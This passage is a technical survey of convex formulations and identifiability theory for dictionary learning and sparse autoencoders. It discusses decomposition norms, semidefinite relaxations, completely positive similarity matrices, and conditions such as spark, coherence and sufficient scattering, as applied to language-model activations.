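Write $w_j$ for atom $j$ and $z_j$ for its row of the code, which lists how strongly the atom is active on each of the $N$ inputs. Bach and colleagues penalise every atom and every row:

$$\min_{W,Z}\ \tfrac12\|X-WZ\|_F^2+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\|w_j\|_a^2+\|z_j\|_c^2\right).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_a$ and $\|\cdot\|_c$ can be any norms, and any convex loss can replace the squared error. The two norms that matter most are the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary length.

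Doubling an atom and halving its row leaves the product unchanged, so each pair can be rescaled freely. The penalty is smallest when the two norms are equal, and it then equals $\sum_j\|w_j\|_a\|z_j\|_c$. If every atom has unit norm, this simplifies to $\sum_j\|z_j\|_c$. With the $\ell_1$ norm on the rows, that is the sparse autoencoder's penalty summed over all inputs.

Dorrell applied the same rescaling to two SAE losses. One fixes the atoms at unit length. The other, which Anthropic researchers used in 2024, multiplies each code entry by the length of its atom. The two losses have the same optimal solutions up to scale, so any improvement from switching between them must come from easier optimisation.

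Now let $\|M\|_D$ be the lowest cost of writing a matrix $M$ as $WZ$ with any number of atoms. Take a factorisation of $M_1$ and one of $M_2$, each within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost. Put the two dictionaries side by side and stack the two codes. This gives a factorisation of $M_1+M_2$ whose cost is the sum of the two costs, so letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero,

$$\|M_1+M_2\|_D\ \le\ \|M_1\|_D+\|M_2\|_D.$$

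This is the triangle inequality, and doubling $M$ doubles $\|M\|_D$, so $\|\cdot\|_D$ is a norm and therefore convex. Bach and colleagues call it a decomposition norm.

The combined dictionary has as many atoms as the two original dictionaries together, so the argument only works if the number of atoms is unlimited. With a limit of one atom, two rank-one matrices each have a finite objective value, but their average usually has rank two and can't be factorised within that limit.

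The learning problem is now to minimise $\frac12\|X-M\|_F^2+\tau\|M\|_D$ over $M$, and every local solution is a global one. But computing the norm may take exponential time, and an algorithm that searches over $W$ and $Z$ can still get stuck at a poor local solution, however many atoms it has. Bach and colleagues conjectured that the optimal factorisation may need an unbounded number of atoms. Bach (2013) later showed in *Convex relaxations of structured matrix factorizations* that $dN$ atoms are always enough, one for each entry of the matrix.

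### When the best dictionary is a copy of the data

In two cases the norm has a simple formula. With $\ell_2$ norms on both atoms and rows, it is the nuclear norm, which needs few atoms but gives dense codes. With an $\ell_1$ norm on the rows, whatever the norm on the atoms, it is

$$\|M\|_D=\sum_{i=1}^N\|m_i\|_a,$$

where $m_i$ is column $i$ of $M$. This is the sum of the norms of the data points.

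This happens because a weighted sum of unit vectors can be no longer than the sum of the absolute weights, the same inequality that favoured the true features in the earlier two-feature example. The absolute weights for input $i$ must therefore sum to at least $\|m_i\|_a$, and a single atom pointing in the input's direction achieves this minimum. With unlimited atoms, every input can have its own. The code then has one nonzero entry per input, which is as sparse as possible, but the dictionary is only a rescaled copy of the data.

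Suppose one feature lies along $(1,0)$ and another along $(0,1)$, and the data are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. With the two true features as unit-length atoms, the code entries add up to $1+1+2=4$. A third unit-length atom along $(1,1)$ can represent the last point at strength $\sqrt2$, which lowers the total to $2+\sqrt2\approx3.41$. This total equals the sum of the lengths of the three data points, so no dictionary of unit-length atoms does better. The extra atom represents both features at once, but a person labelling the atoms would count it as a third feature.

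In the earlier example, where the two features never occurred together, copying the data and finding the features were the same thing.

With squared error, the solution shortens each data point by $\tau$ without changing its direction, or sets it to zero if its length is less than $\tau$. The method treats each data point independently, so it finds no shared structure. If the atoms also have an $\ell_1$ penalty, each entry of the matrix shrinks towards zero independently of the others.

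### Making shared atoms cheaper

An atom that is active at strength 1 on 100 inputs costs 100 under the $\ell_1$ norm but only 10 under the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm therefore encourages inputs to share atoms, while the $\ell_1$ norm encourages sparse codes. Bach and colleagues combined them, keeping the $\ell_2$ norm on the atoms:

$$\|z\|_c^2=(1-\nu)\|z\|_1^2+\nu\|z\|_2^2,\qquad 0\le\nu\le1.$$

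They also proved that if the loss is differentiable, any other norm that increases with both $\|z\|_1$ and $\|z\|_2$ gives the same solution for some choice of $\nu$ and $\tau$, so the exact form of the mixture hardly matters.

For the three data points above, the costs of three dictionaries are:

| Dictionary | $\nu=0$ | $\nu=0.7$ | $\nu=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the data (3 atoms) | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
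| The true features (2 atoms) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 2.83 |
| The singular vectors (2 atoms) | 4.24 | 3.26 | 2.73 |

Of these three, the true features have the lowest objective value when $\nu$ is between about 0.54 and 0.79, but they are still not the optimum. At $\nu=0.7$, tilting the two atoms towards each other by 5 degrees lowers the objective to 3.19. The tilt requires small negative code entries, so a nonnegative code would rule it out. Even in this tiny example, minimizing the mixed norm recovers the features only approximately, and only with a suitable $\nu$.

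### A lower bound from semidefinite programming

Nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for the mixed norm, so Bach and colleagues relaxed it a second time. Let $A=Z^\top Z=\sum_j z_jz_j^\top$, an $N\times N$ matrix, and define

$$F(A)=(1-\nu)\sum_{i,k}|A_{ik}|+\nu\,\mathrm{tr}\,A.$$

For a single row, $F(z_jz_j^\top)$ is exactly $\|z_j\|_c^2$. For a fixed code, the best dictionary has a closed form, and its contribution to the cost is $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(MA^{-1}M^\top)$. The only difficult part left is $\sum_jF(z_jz_j^\top)$, which depends on the individual rows. Because $F$ satisfies the triangle inequality, this sum is at least $F(A)$, so

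$$\|M\|_D\ \ge\ \min_{A\succeq0}\ \tfrac12F(A)+\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(MA^{-1}M^\top).$$

Here $A\succeq0$ means that $A$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The right-hand side is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. It also gives an upper bound on how far any given dictionary and code are from optimal.

The bound loses information when positive and negative products cancel. For example, with two inputs and $\nu=0$, the squared $\ell_1$ norms of the dense rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ sum to 8, while those of the sparse rows $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\sqrt2)$ sum to 4. Both pairs give $A=2I$ and $F(A)=4$, so $A$ alone doesn't determine whether the code is sparse.

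A rounding step therefore has to look for a sparse code. Bach and colleagues started from the relaxed solution and minimised over $Z$ a weighted average of the easy penalty $F(Z^\top Z)$ and the true penalty $\sum_jF(z_jz_j^\top)$, gradually shifting the weight to the true one. The first problem in this sequence has no bad local minima, so the search has a good starting point by the time it reaches the last problem, which may have some.

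### Where the convex method lost

Bach and colleagues used synthetic data to compare the method with a non-convex one, standard sparse dictionary learning with a limited number of atoms. They drew 10, 20 or 40 random unit atoms in 10 or 20 dimensions and generated 100 or 200 data points, each combining 2, 4 or 8 atoms with normally distributed strengths. They then added noise about 0.6 times the overall size of the signal and measured how well each method recovered the noiseless matrix. They set each method's two tuning parameters using the noiseless matrix, so the results show each method at its best.

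The table shows selected results for 100 data points, averaged over 10 repetitions. The numbers are percentage changes in squared error relative to denoising with an SVD, so negative is better.

| Dimensions | Atoms | Active per point | Non-convex | Convex, rounded | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 | −40.8 | −11.6 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | −6.6 | −8.9 | −9.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | −1.2 | −3.1 | −0.9 |
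| 10 | 40 | 4 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 8 | +10.9 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

The non-convex method performed much better when codes were very sparse and the dictionary was small. The convex method did better with larger dictionaries or denser codes, where local minima often left the non-convex method worse than a plain SVD. But in the densest cases the convex method barely improved on the SVD, so its main advantage there was that it avoided doing worse than the SVD.

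More data could change which method did better. With 20 dimensions and 20 atoms, 4 of them active, going from 100 to 200 points took the non-convex method from −1.2 to −12.1, but the rounded convex method only from −3.1 to −5.5.

It's hard to say which method would work better for a sparse autoencoder. Its codes are very sparse and its training data plentiful, which favoured the non-convex method, but its dictionary is much wider than the layer, which favoured the convex one. None of the simulations came close to thousands of dimensions. They also measured only denoising, which a method could do well without finding any true atoms. Bach and colleagues thought it inappropriate to compare atoms while identifiability was unsettled.

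The semidefinite program scales poorly too. For a million tokens, $A$ has a trillion entries. Bach and colleagues avoided using $A$ directly by optimising over a $Z$ with few rows and adding rows when necessary, but they tried this on at most 200 points.

### Other structures and weak guarantees

Norms treat a matrix and its negative alike, which is a poor fit for nonnegative codes. Bach therefore replaced norms with gauge functions. The gauge of a convex set containing the origin is the smallest factor by which the set must be scaled to include a given point. If no scaling is enough, the gauge is infinite. To apply this to factorisation, choose a set $\mathcal W$ of allowed atoms and a set $\mathcal Z$ of allowed code rows, and define

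$$\Theta(M)=\inf\Big\{\sum_j c_j\ :\ M=\sum_j c_j\,w_jz_j^\top,\ c_j\ge0,\ w_j\in\mathcal W,\ z_j\in\mathcal Z\Big\}.$$

This construction is the same as the atomic norm's except that it doesn't require symmetry, so the code can, for example, be nonnegative or restricted to zeros and ones. A matrix that the allowed pieces can't produce gets an infinite penalty.

Bach also worked out how far the semidefinite bounds can fall below the true value. When both norms are $\ell_p$ norms with $p\ge2$, which don't encourage sparsity, the true value is less than 2.3 times the bound, or less than 1.3 times if one of them is the $\ell_2$ norm. For the mixed sparse-coding norm, the factor can be as large as $\sqrt{\min(d,N)}$. That is 64 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions and at least as many inputs, which is too loose to be very informative about any particular dictionary. The bound is exact at $\nu=0$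 and $\nu=1$, but the norm already has a simple formula in those cases. For nonnegative codes, which most SAEs use, Bach's argument gives no guarantee.

The relaxation can still be a useful starting point. In Bach's experiments, an alternating search for the best pair of atom and code row found better pairs when it started from the relaxed solution.

Richard, Obozinski and Vert (2014), in *Tight convex relaxations for sparse matrix factorization*, considered the 2008 relaxations too coarse. They added the assumption that each atom has at most $k$ nonzero entries and each code row at most $q$, with both numbers known in advance. Their $(k,q)$-trace norm is the smallest total weight needed to write a matrix as a weighted sum of unit-norm rank-one matrices with these sparsity limits. It equals the sum of the entries' absolute values when $k=q=1$, and the nuclear norm when $k$ and $q$ are unrestricted.

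With the stricter building blocks, a matrix can be recovered from fewer measurements. For an $n\times n$ matrix made of a single such building block, with $k=q=\sqrt n$ and nonzero entries of equal size within each factor, Richard and colleagues showed that on the order of $\sqrt n\log n$ random measurements are enough. Recovery with the nuclear norm takes on the order of $n$, as does recovery with any weighted sum of the nuclear norm and the $\ell_1$ norm of the whole matrix. The advantage disappears for sparse vectors, so it depends on the matrix being both sparse and low-rank.

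This norm is convex but NP-hard to use, because finding the best single piece includes one-component sparse PCA as a special case, and that is already NP-hard. Richard and colleagues used a heuristic that keeps a list of blocks of rows and columns, solves the convex problem on those blocks, and then looks for a new block that would improve the result. The search repeatedly multiplies by the gradient matrix and keeps only the largest entries, so it can miss a useful block.

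For activations, $k$ can be set to $d$ to allow dense atoms. The number $q$ is harder to choose because it limits how many inputs an atom can be active on. Common features would need a much larger $q$ than rare ones, and nobody knows these frequencies beforehand. A top-$k$ SAE instead limits how many atoms are active on each input, so an atom can be active on any number of inputs.

### Optimising similarities instead of codes

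The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ of the matrix $A=Z^\top Z$ is the inner product of the codes for inputs $i$ and $k$. Dorrell and colleagues call $A$ the representational similarity matrix, $Q$, and optimise over it directly. Their work comes from neuroscience, where $z$ describes the firing rates of neurons and so can't be negative.

Their simplest problem is to find firing rates from which a linear readout can produce given targets, using the least energy. The average squared firing rate is the trace of $Q$ divided by $N$, which is linear in $Q$. The size of the readout weights is also a convex function of $Q$. Exchanging two neurons changes $Z$ but not $Q$, so the neuron-swapping problem disappears too.

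The allowed matrices are the completely positive matrices, which have the form $Z^\top Z$ where $Z\ge0$ can have any number of rows. They form a convex set by the same stacking argument as before. If $Z$ is $Z_1/\sqrt2$ stacked on top of $Z_2/\sqrt2$, then $Z^\top Z$ is the average of $Z_1^\top Z_1$ and $Z_2^\top Z_2$.

Dorrell applied this to the SAE loss, but with no encoder, so that the code can take whatever nonnegative values minimise the loss. Solving for the best dictionary and bias leaves

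$$\min_Q\ \mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}I+\bar Q\big)^{-1}\bar X^\top\bar X\Big]+\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}\quad\text{with } Q \text{ completely positive.}$$

The bars mean that the average over inputs has been subtracted from the activations in $\bar X$ and from the codes used to form $\bar Q$. The first term accounts for the reconstruction error and the size of the atoms. The second is the sparsity penalty, because the sum of all entries of $Q$ equals $\sum_j\|z_j\|_1^2$ when the $z_j$ have no negative entries.

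A dictionary with $m$ atoms can only produce matrices $Q$ that have a nonnegative factor $Z$ with at most $m$ rows, and that restriction isn't convex. But an $N\times N$ completely positive matrix never needs more than $N(N+1)/2$ rows, so with at least that many atoms the restriction has no effect and the whole problem is convex. That is 500,500 atoms for 1,000 inputs and about 500 billion for a million inputs. Dorrell and colleagues state the requirement as more neurons than data points. This leaves the ordinary rank of $Q$ unrestricted, but a nonnegative factor can need more rows than the rank.

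Even with nonnegative codes, there is no efficient algorithm, because testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Part of the trouble with the semidefinite bound above was that positive and negative products could cancel. Nonnegative codes rule out cancellation, so the penalty is now exact and the only difficulty is describing the allowed set. It is easy to check that a matrix has no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues. For up to four inputs, these two conditions are equivalent to complete positivity, but for five or more, some matrices satisfy both without being completely positive.

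Dorrell and colleagues mention approximating the set from outside with increasingly tight sets, or optimising $Z$ directly and then trying to prove that the result is globally optimal. For narrower dictionaries, they suggest limiting the nuclear norm of $Q$ instead of its rank. Since $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues, its nuclear norm is its trace, which is the total squared activity of the code. Limiting it therefore places an $\ell_2$ limit on the code, much like the $\nu$ term in the mixed norm.

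So far the formulation has been more useful for proofs than for computation. If the solution with an unlimited dictionary needs only a few atoms, it also solves the problem with a limited dictionary. Dorrell and colleagues used this to prove when one form of semi-nonnegative factorisation recovers the true factors.

### One atom per ray

Dorrell also worked out what the optimal dictionary looks like when its width is unlimited. If two atoms pointing in different directions are both active on an input, a single new atom pointing from the bias $b$ towards that input would reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. So in the global optimum, each input is either represented by atoms in a single direction or not represented at all.

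This is the copy-the-data result with a bias added, and the bias can make the dictionary much smaller. Inputs on the same ray from $b$ can share an atom. With the SAE loss used earlier, inputs within $\lambda/2$ of $b$ need no atom at all. The smallest optimal dictionary has one atom for each ray from $b$ that contains a remaining input. For small $\lambda$, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. When Dorrell trained a 30-atom dictionary on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four atoms were ever active, one for each arm.

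The result also explains why a single difference atom did better than the true atoms in the earlier two-feature example once the bias was free. When $b$ is at or near one feature, a single ray from $b$ reaches the other.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions and some noise, so two inputs almost never lie on exactly the same ray. Even noiseless data can lie on many rays. Ten features with linearly independent directions, each either off or on at a fixed strength, give 1,023 nonzero combinations, each on its own ray. If the strengths vary, the number of possible rays is unlimited.

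As an SAE gets wider, its objective favours ever finer categories, and the dictionary converges on the features that generated the data only if those features mostly occur alone. Dorrell thinks this is why a feature for base64 text in a small SAE splits in a larger one into separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. A lower loss in a wider SAE is therefore weak evidence that its additional atoms are features of the network, since they may be combinations of features already in the dictionary. The sparsity penalty can't prevent this, because using such combinations lowers the penalty. The limit on the dictionary's width forces inputs to share atoms, and the convex formulation removes that limit.

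Current SAEs are far from this limit of one atom per input, because they train on far more tokens than they have atoms. A standard encoder also makes copying harder, because it can activate an atom on one input alone only if a hyperplane separates that input from all the others. Such hyperplanes are common in high dimensions, however, which weakens this obstacle. Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active atoms doesn't remove the problem, because a dictionary with one atom per input still reconstructs every input perfectly with a single active atom.

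## When do the data determine the factors?

Even an algorithm that always found the best-fitting dictionary would be of little use if a different dictionary fitted just as well. Whether such an alternative exists depends on the true dictionary and on how the features combine across inputs. The easiest case is when the dictionary is already known.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

With more atoms than dimensions, many codes reproduce the same activation, so a code can be unique only among sparse codes. This uniqueness depends on the spark of the dictionary, which Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, define as the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms each. The difference between two such codes would combine at most $2k$ atoms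 to give zero, so those atoms would be linearly dependent.

The atoms $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$ have spark 3, since no two are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. This guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. In $d$ dimensions the spark is at most $d+1$, so the guarantee covers at most $d/2$ active atoms. Random atoms have spark $d+1$ with probability one, but computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard.

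A cheaper test uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. (This is a different quantity from the coherence of a subspace, which mattered for missing entries.) The matrix of inner products among $p$ atoms has ones on its diagonal and entries of size at most $\mu$ elsewhere, so it is invertible whenever $(p-1)\mu<1$. The spark is therefore at least $1+1/\mu$, and codes are unique if

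$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

A coherence of 0.1 gives a bound of 5.5, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 5 active atoms. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that under the same condition, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries finds the sparsest code.

Current SAEs are far outside this range. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time on a 768-dimensional layer of the language model Pythia-160M. For 40 active atoms, the coherence would have to be below $1/79$, or about 0.013. No dictionary of that shape can achieve this. The Welch bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to SAEs, imply that $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions have coherence at least

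$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}},$$

which is 0.033 here. Coherence can therefore never guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active atoms in such an SAE. Larger SAEs are further away. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses SAEs for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with hundreds of active features out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Even for 100 active out of 100,000, a layer would need about 28,000 dimensions before any dictionary could pass the test.

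Nelson and colleagues point out that trained dictionaries also often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. The coherence of such a dictionary is close to 1, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active atom. Coherence overstates the problem, because a nonnegative code can't swap an atom for its opposite and because coherence depends only on the worst pair. For SAEs trained on vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the inner products between atoms were sharply concentrated around zero.

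The restricted isometry property concerns groups of atoms instead of pairs. As in the matrix version, it requires $\|Wz\|^2$ to be within a factor $1\pm\delta$ of $\|z\|^2$ for every sufficiently sparse $z$. There are far too many groups to check, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for the atoms active on either of two observed inputs. To estimate how nearly it holds, they took groups of 80 atoms that responded most strongly to the same input and measured how far the eigenvalues of their inner-product matrix were from 1. The average squared deviation was 0.183 for a standard top-$k$ SAE on Pythia, compared with about $79/768\approx0.10$ for random atoms. Adding a penalty on the deviation lowered it to 0.114 for an SAE with signed codes. So atoms that respond strongly to the same input overlap more than random ones, but not enormously more. However, the property depends on the worst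 group, which could deviate much more than the average.

### The edges of the data cone

Now suppose the dictionary is unknown but the code is nonnegative. Every activation then lies in the cone generated by the atoms, which in two dimensions is the wedge between them. Conversely, any dictionary whose cone contains the data fits them exactly.

Nonnegative combinations of the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ fill a wedge from 0 to 53 degrees. The coordinate axes also fit the data, because they span a wider wedge that contains this one. Choosing the narrowest wedge that contains the data helps. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, some data lie along each feature's direction, so the edges of the narrowest wedge are the two feature directions, however many other inputs mix the features.

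If every input mixes both features, the edges of the narrowest wedge containing the data don't match the feature directions. Suppose the most extreme inputs are twice the first feature plus the second, $(2.6,0.8)$, and the first plus twice the second, $(2.2,1.6)$. These lie at 17 and 36 degrees, so the narrowest wedge has a mixture along each edge. Any wedge that contains this range also fits, so the data can't identify the true edges, which are at 0 and 53 degrees.

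Separability is the condition that each feature occurs alone on at least one input. Donoho and Stodden introduced it to nonnegative factorisation in 2003. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to satellite and aerial imaging, where it means that each material on the ground appears alone in at least one pixel.

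A weaker condition is enough when there are three or more features. A code is *sufficiently scattered* if the cone generated by its columns contains the round cone

$$\mathcal C=\left\{z:\ \textstyle\sum_j z_j\ \ge\ \sqrt{m-1}\,\|z\|_2\right\},$$

a formula given in *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020), together with a technical condition on where the two cones touch. With three features, we can rescale every code to sum to 1 and draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure features. The round cone becomes the disc inscribed in the triangle. Separability requires data at all three corners, whereas sufficient scattering only requires the data to surround the disc. As *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) emphasises, no data point has to touch a true atom.

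With three features, for example, it is enough if each pair sometimes occurs without the third feature, with one member of the pair more than twice as strong as the other in some inputs and the reverse in others. No feature has to occur alone. With two features, though, the round cone is the whole nonnegative quadrant, so the weaker condition reduces to separability. This is why the two-feature example needed pure inputs.

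If both factors are nonnegative and sufficiently scattered, the factorisation is unique. Activations rarely meet this condition, because their atoms normally have negative entries. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) instead chooses the dictionary with the smallest volume. Then only the code has to be scattered, and the atoms can have entries of any sign as long as they are linearly independent, which rules out superposition.

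Some conditions are easy to check but too restrictive. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) considers matrices in which each feature has an input where it occurs alone and a coordinate that responds to it alone. The feature's contribution to $X$ is then that input's column times that coordinate's row, divided by the entry where they cross. The second requirement gives every feature its own neuron, and such features could be found without a dictionary.

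### Theorems for an unknown sparse dictionary

Sparsity can take the place of nonnegativity. The resulting theorems are either global, meaning that every best solution is the true dictionary, or local, meaning only that the true dictionary is better than nearby dictionaries. A local theorem helps when a search starts close to the true dictionary. The theorems also differ in whether the dictionary is complete, with as many linearly independent atoms as dimensions, or overcomplete, with more atoms than dimensions. The main results below all assume noiseless data.

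| Result | Dictionary | Guarantee | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer (2015) | Overcomplete | Global, for codes with at most $k$ nonzeros | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ |
| Cohen and Gillis (2019) | Complete | Global, for codes with at most $k$ nonzeros | Order $m^3/(m-k)^2$ |
| Gribonval and Schnass (2010) | Complete | Local, for the $\ell_1$ penalty | Order $m\log m$ |
| Wu and Yu (2018) | Complete | Local, for the $\ell_1$ penalty | Order $m\log m$ |
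| Sun and Huang (2025) | Overcomplete | Global, for $\ell_1$ plus volume | Order $(m^2/d)\log(m^2/d)$ |

Hillar and Sommer assume that the spark is greater than $2k$ and that every set of $k$ atoms is active for many inputs. Each set spans a subspace. With enough inputs in general position, the data determine these subspaces, and their intersections determine the atoms. But with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, there are about $10^{96}$ sets, so no training run could include inputs for more than a tiny fraction of them.

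Cohen and Gillis avoid this explosion for complete dictionaries by using the subspaces spanned by all atoms but one. If a fixed share of the code entries is zero and the inputs are well spread among these subspaces, the number of inputs only has to grow in proportion to $m$. Without enough spread, two different dictionaries can fit the same data exactly, as Cohen and Gillis showed with nine points in three dimensions, three on each plane spanned by a pair of atoms. This example disproved an earlier published theorem, but randomly placed points would almost never line up that way.

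Gribonval and Schnass studied the $\ell_1$ penalty with unit-length atoms. They assumed that each atom is active independently with the same probability and normally distributed strength, and showed that the true dictionary is a local minimum if its atoms overlap little enough. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found a much sharper condition, which is also almost necessary. If exactly $k$ random atoms are active on each input and every two atoms have inner product $\mu$, it is

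$$\sqrt{k}\,|\mu|<1-\frac{k-1}{m-1}.$$

With 1,000 atoms and $\mu=0.1$, this allows up to 84 active atoms. The earlier condition depends on the overlap with all the other atoms at once and fails for this dictionary at every sparsity level. Later work extended the local results to overcomplete dictionaries and to noisy data with outliers.

The true dictionary can be a local minimum of the penalty without being the global minimum. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2020) gives an example with two orthogonal atoms, each active on 67% of inputs. When both are active, their strengths are nearly equal in size, with the same or opposite signs. The true atoms have an average penalty of 10.75, but atoms rotated by 45 degrees have only 10.59, because each rotated atom represents a common combination on its own. The true dictionary is still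 the only *sharp* local minimum here, meaning that the penalty rises at least in proportion to the distance moved in any direction. Wang, Wu and Yu proved that under broad assumptions no false dictionary is a sharp minimum when data are unlimited, and they devised a numerical test for sharpness.

They also found that nonnegative codes make the local problem easier. In the example with 1,000 atoms and $\mu=0.1$, taking the absolute values of the strengths raises the limit from 84 active atoms to 550. The method tends to mix atoms that point in similar directions, but this tendency is counteracted when features are positively active together.

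Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, obtained a global result for overcomplete dictionaries by changing the objective. With the weights in their formula worked out, it is

$$\min_{X=WZ}\ \tfrac12\log\det(WW^\top)+\sqrt{d\,\textstyle\sum_j\|z_j\|_1^2}.$$

The first term measures the volume of the dictionary and replaces the rule that atoms have unit length. The true dictionary is the only minimiser, up to the order and sign of its atoms after a suitable scaling, if the rows of the code are scattered widely enough in a cube. The code is also unique if the $\ell_1$ penalty recovers every sufficiently sparse code from the true dictionary. Given enough inputs, codes with random active atoms and normally distributed strengths satisfy the scattering condition with high probability. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions,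 the required number is about 220,000 times an unspecified constant, which is well within reach of SAE training.

The objective is NP-hard to minimise, though, and differs from the one SAEs use. Sun and Huang tested it only with 20 atoms in 10 dimensions, where a simple alternating search recovered the dictionary almost exactly.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for the SAE loss in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time, provided that no two atoms have a positive inner product. At most $2d$ vectors can satisfy this last condition in $d$ dimensions, so it fails for any dictionary more than twice as wide as the layer. These theorems also usually assume that the number of atoms is known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) removes this assumption by identifying the smallest set of features that satisfies its conditions.

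### An exact condition

Most of these results give sufficient conditions, so data that fail them may still determine the factors. Dorrell and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for one form of semi-nonnegative factorisation. The data are $X=WS$, where the columns of $W$, the atoms, are linearly independent and the rows of $S$, called sources, are the true features' strengths. An autoencoder with linear maps and biases must reconstruct $X$ perfectly from nonnegative activity while minimising the average squared activity plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of its weights. The sources count as recovered when each neuron depends on at most one source and every source has a neuron that depends on it. The proof relies on the problem being convex in the similarity matrix.

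To state the condition, subtract the mean from each source, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Let $r_j$ be the distance from zero to the minimum, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the sources and $G=W^\top W$ the matrix of inner products between atoms. Define a matrix $F$ with diagonal entries $r_j^2$ and off-diagonal entries

$$F_{jk}=\lambda D_jD_kG_{jk}-\lambda(G^{-1})_{jk}-\Sigma_{jk},\qquad D_j^2=\frac{\Sigma_{jj}+r_j^2+\lambda(G^{-1})_{jj}}{\lambda G_{jj}}.$$

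The sources are *tightly scattered* if their convex hull (the smallest convex set containing all the data points) contains the ellipsoid $x^\top F^{-1}x=1$ and touches it only where a technical condition allows. The autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are tightly scattered.

The diagonal of $F$ makes the ellipsoid fit exactly inside a box that extends a distance $r_j$ either side of zero along axis $j$. Sources that reach every corner of this box therefore surround the ellipsoid whichever way it tilts. This depends on which combinations of source values occur, and how often they occur matters only through the means and covariances.

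When the atoms are orthogonal, $F_{jk}$ is $-\Sigma_{jk}$. Positive correlation then tilts the ellipsoid towards inputs where one source is high and the other is low, which correlated data may lack. A few such inputs can be enough to fix this.

Non-orthogonal atoms also add a tilt. For example, two independent features might lie along $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, each on at strength 1 half the time and off otherwise. Every combination occurs, and $r_j^2=0.25$. For small $\lambda$, the off-diagonal entry of $F$ is about $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, which is greater than 0.25, so $F$ has a negative eigenvalue, no ellipsoid exists and the autoencoder mixes the features. If the features' correlation is above 0.2, their covariance brings the entry below 0.25 and the autoencoder recovers them. As with the $\ell_1$ penalty, positive correlation between features offsets the effect of similar directions.

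The same calculation shows that this method is a poor fit for sparse features. If two independent features are each on for a fraction $p$ of inputs, with $p$ at most one half, the cosine between their atoms can't exceed $p$. For features on 1% of the time, the limit is 0.01. Under a penalty on squared activity, rarely active features incur little extra penalty for sharing a neuron, whereas an $\ell_1$ penalty gives them no such reduction.

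### Why a third index helps

The obstacle so far has been that an invertible matrix can be inserted between $W$ and $Z$. This is often impossible with a third-order tensor, which is an array with three indices. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, describe such an array as a stack of matrices with shared factors, $X_t=A\,\mathrm{diag}(c_t)\,B^\top$. Each component keeps the same two vectors in every matrix and changes only in strength. In the simplest case of Kruskal's theorem, the decomposition is unique if $A$ and $B$ each have linearly independent columns and no two components have proportional strengths across the matrices.

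To see why, suppose that $A$ and $B$ are square and no strength is zero. Then

$$X_2X_1^{-1}=A\,\mathrm{diag}(c_2/c_1)\,A^{-1},$$

so the atoms are the eigenvectors of a matrix we can compute, and they are unique if the ratios differ. In the two-feature example, let each feature occur alone, and record the sum of $xx^\top$ over two datasets. If the first dataset has one input per feature and the second has an extra input with the first feature, then

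$$X_2X_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors lie along $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, although the principal directions of either dataset alone are neither.

The number of components can exceed the array's dimensions. For an $n\times n\times n$ array, Borsoi and colleagues give a limit of roughly $n^2/3$. But the third index must change only the components' strengths. Comparing datasets this way works only if the features are uncorrelated in each dataset or their correlations are known.

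### Do language-model activations meet the assumptions?

If SAE codes are representative, separability fails because dozens or hundreds of features are active on each token. Superposition is also a problem for the cone methods. If the atoms include opposite pairs in every direction, their nonnegative combinations fill the whole space and the cone has no edges.

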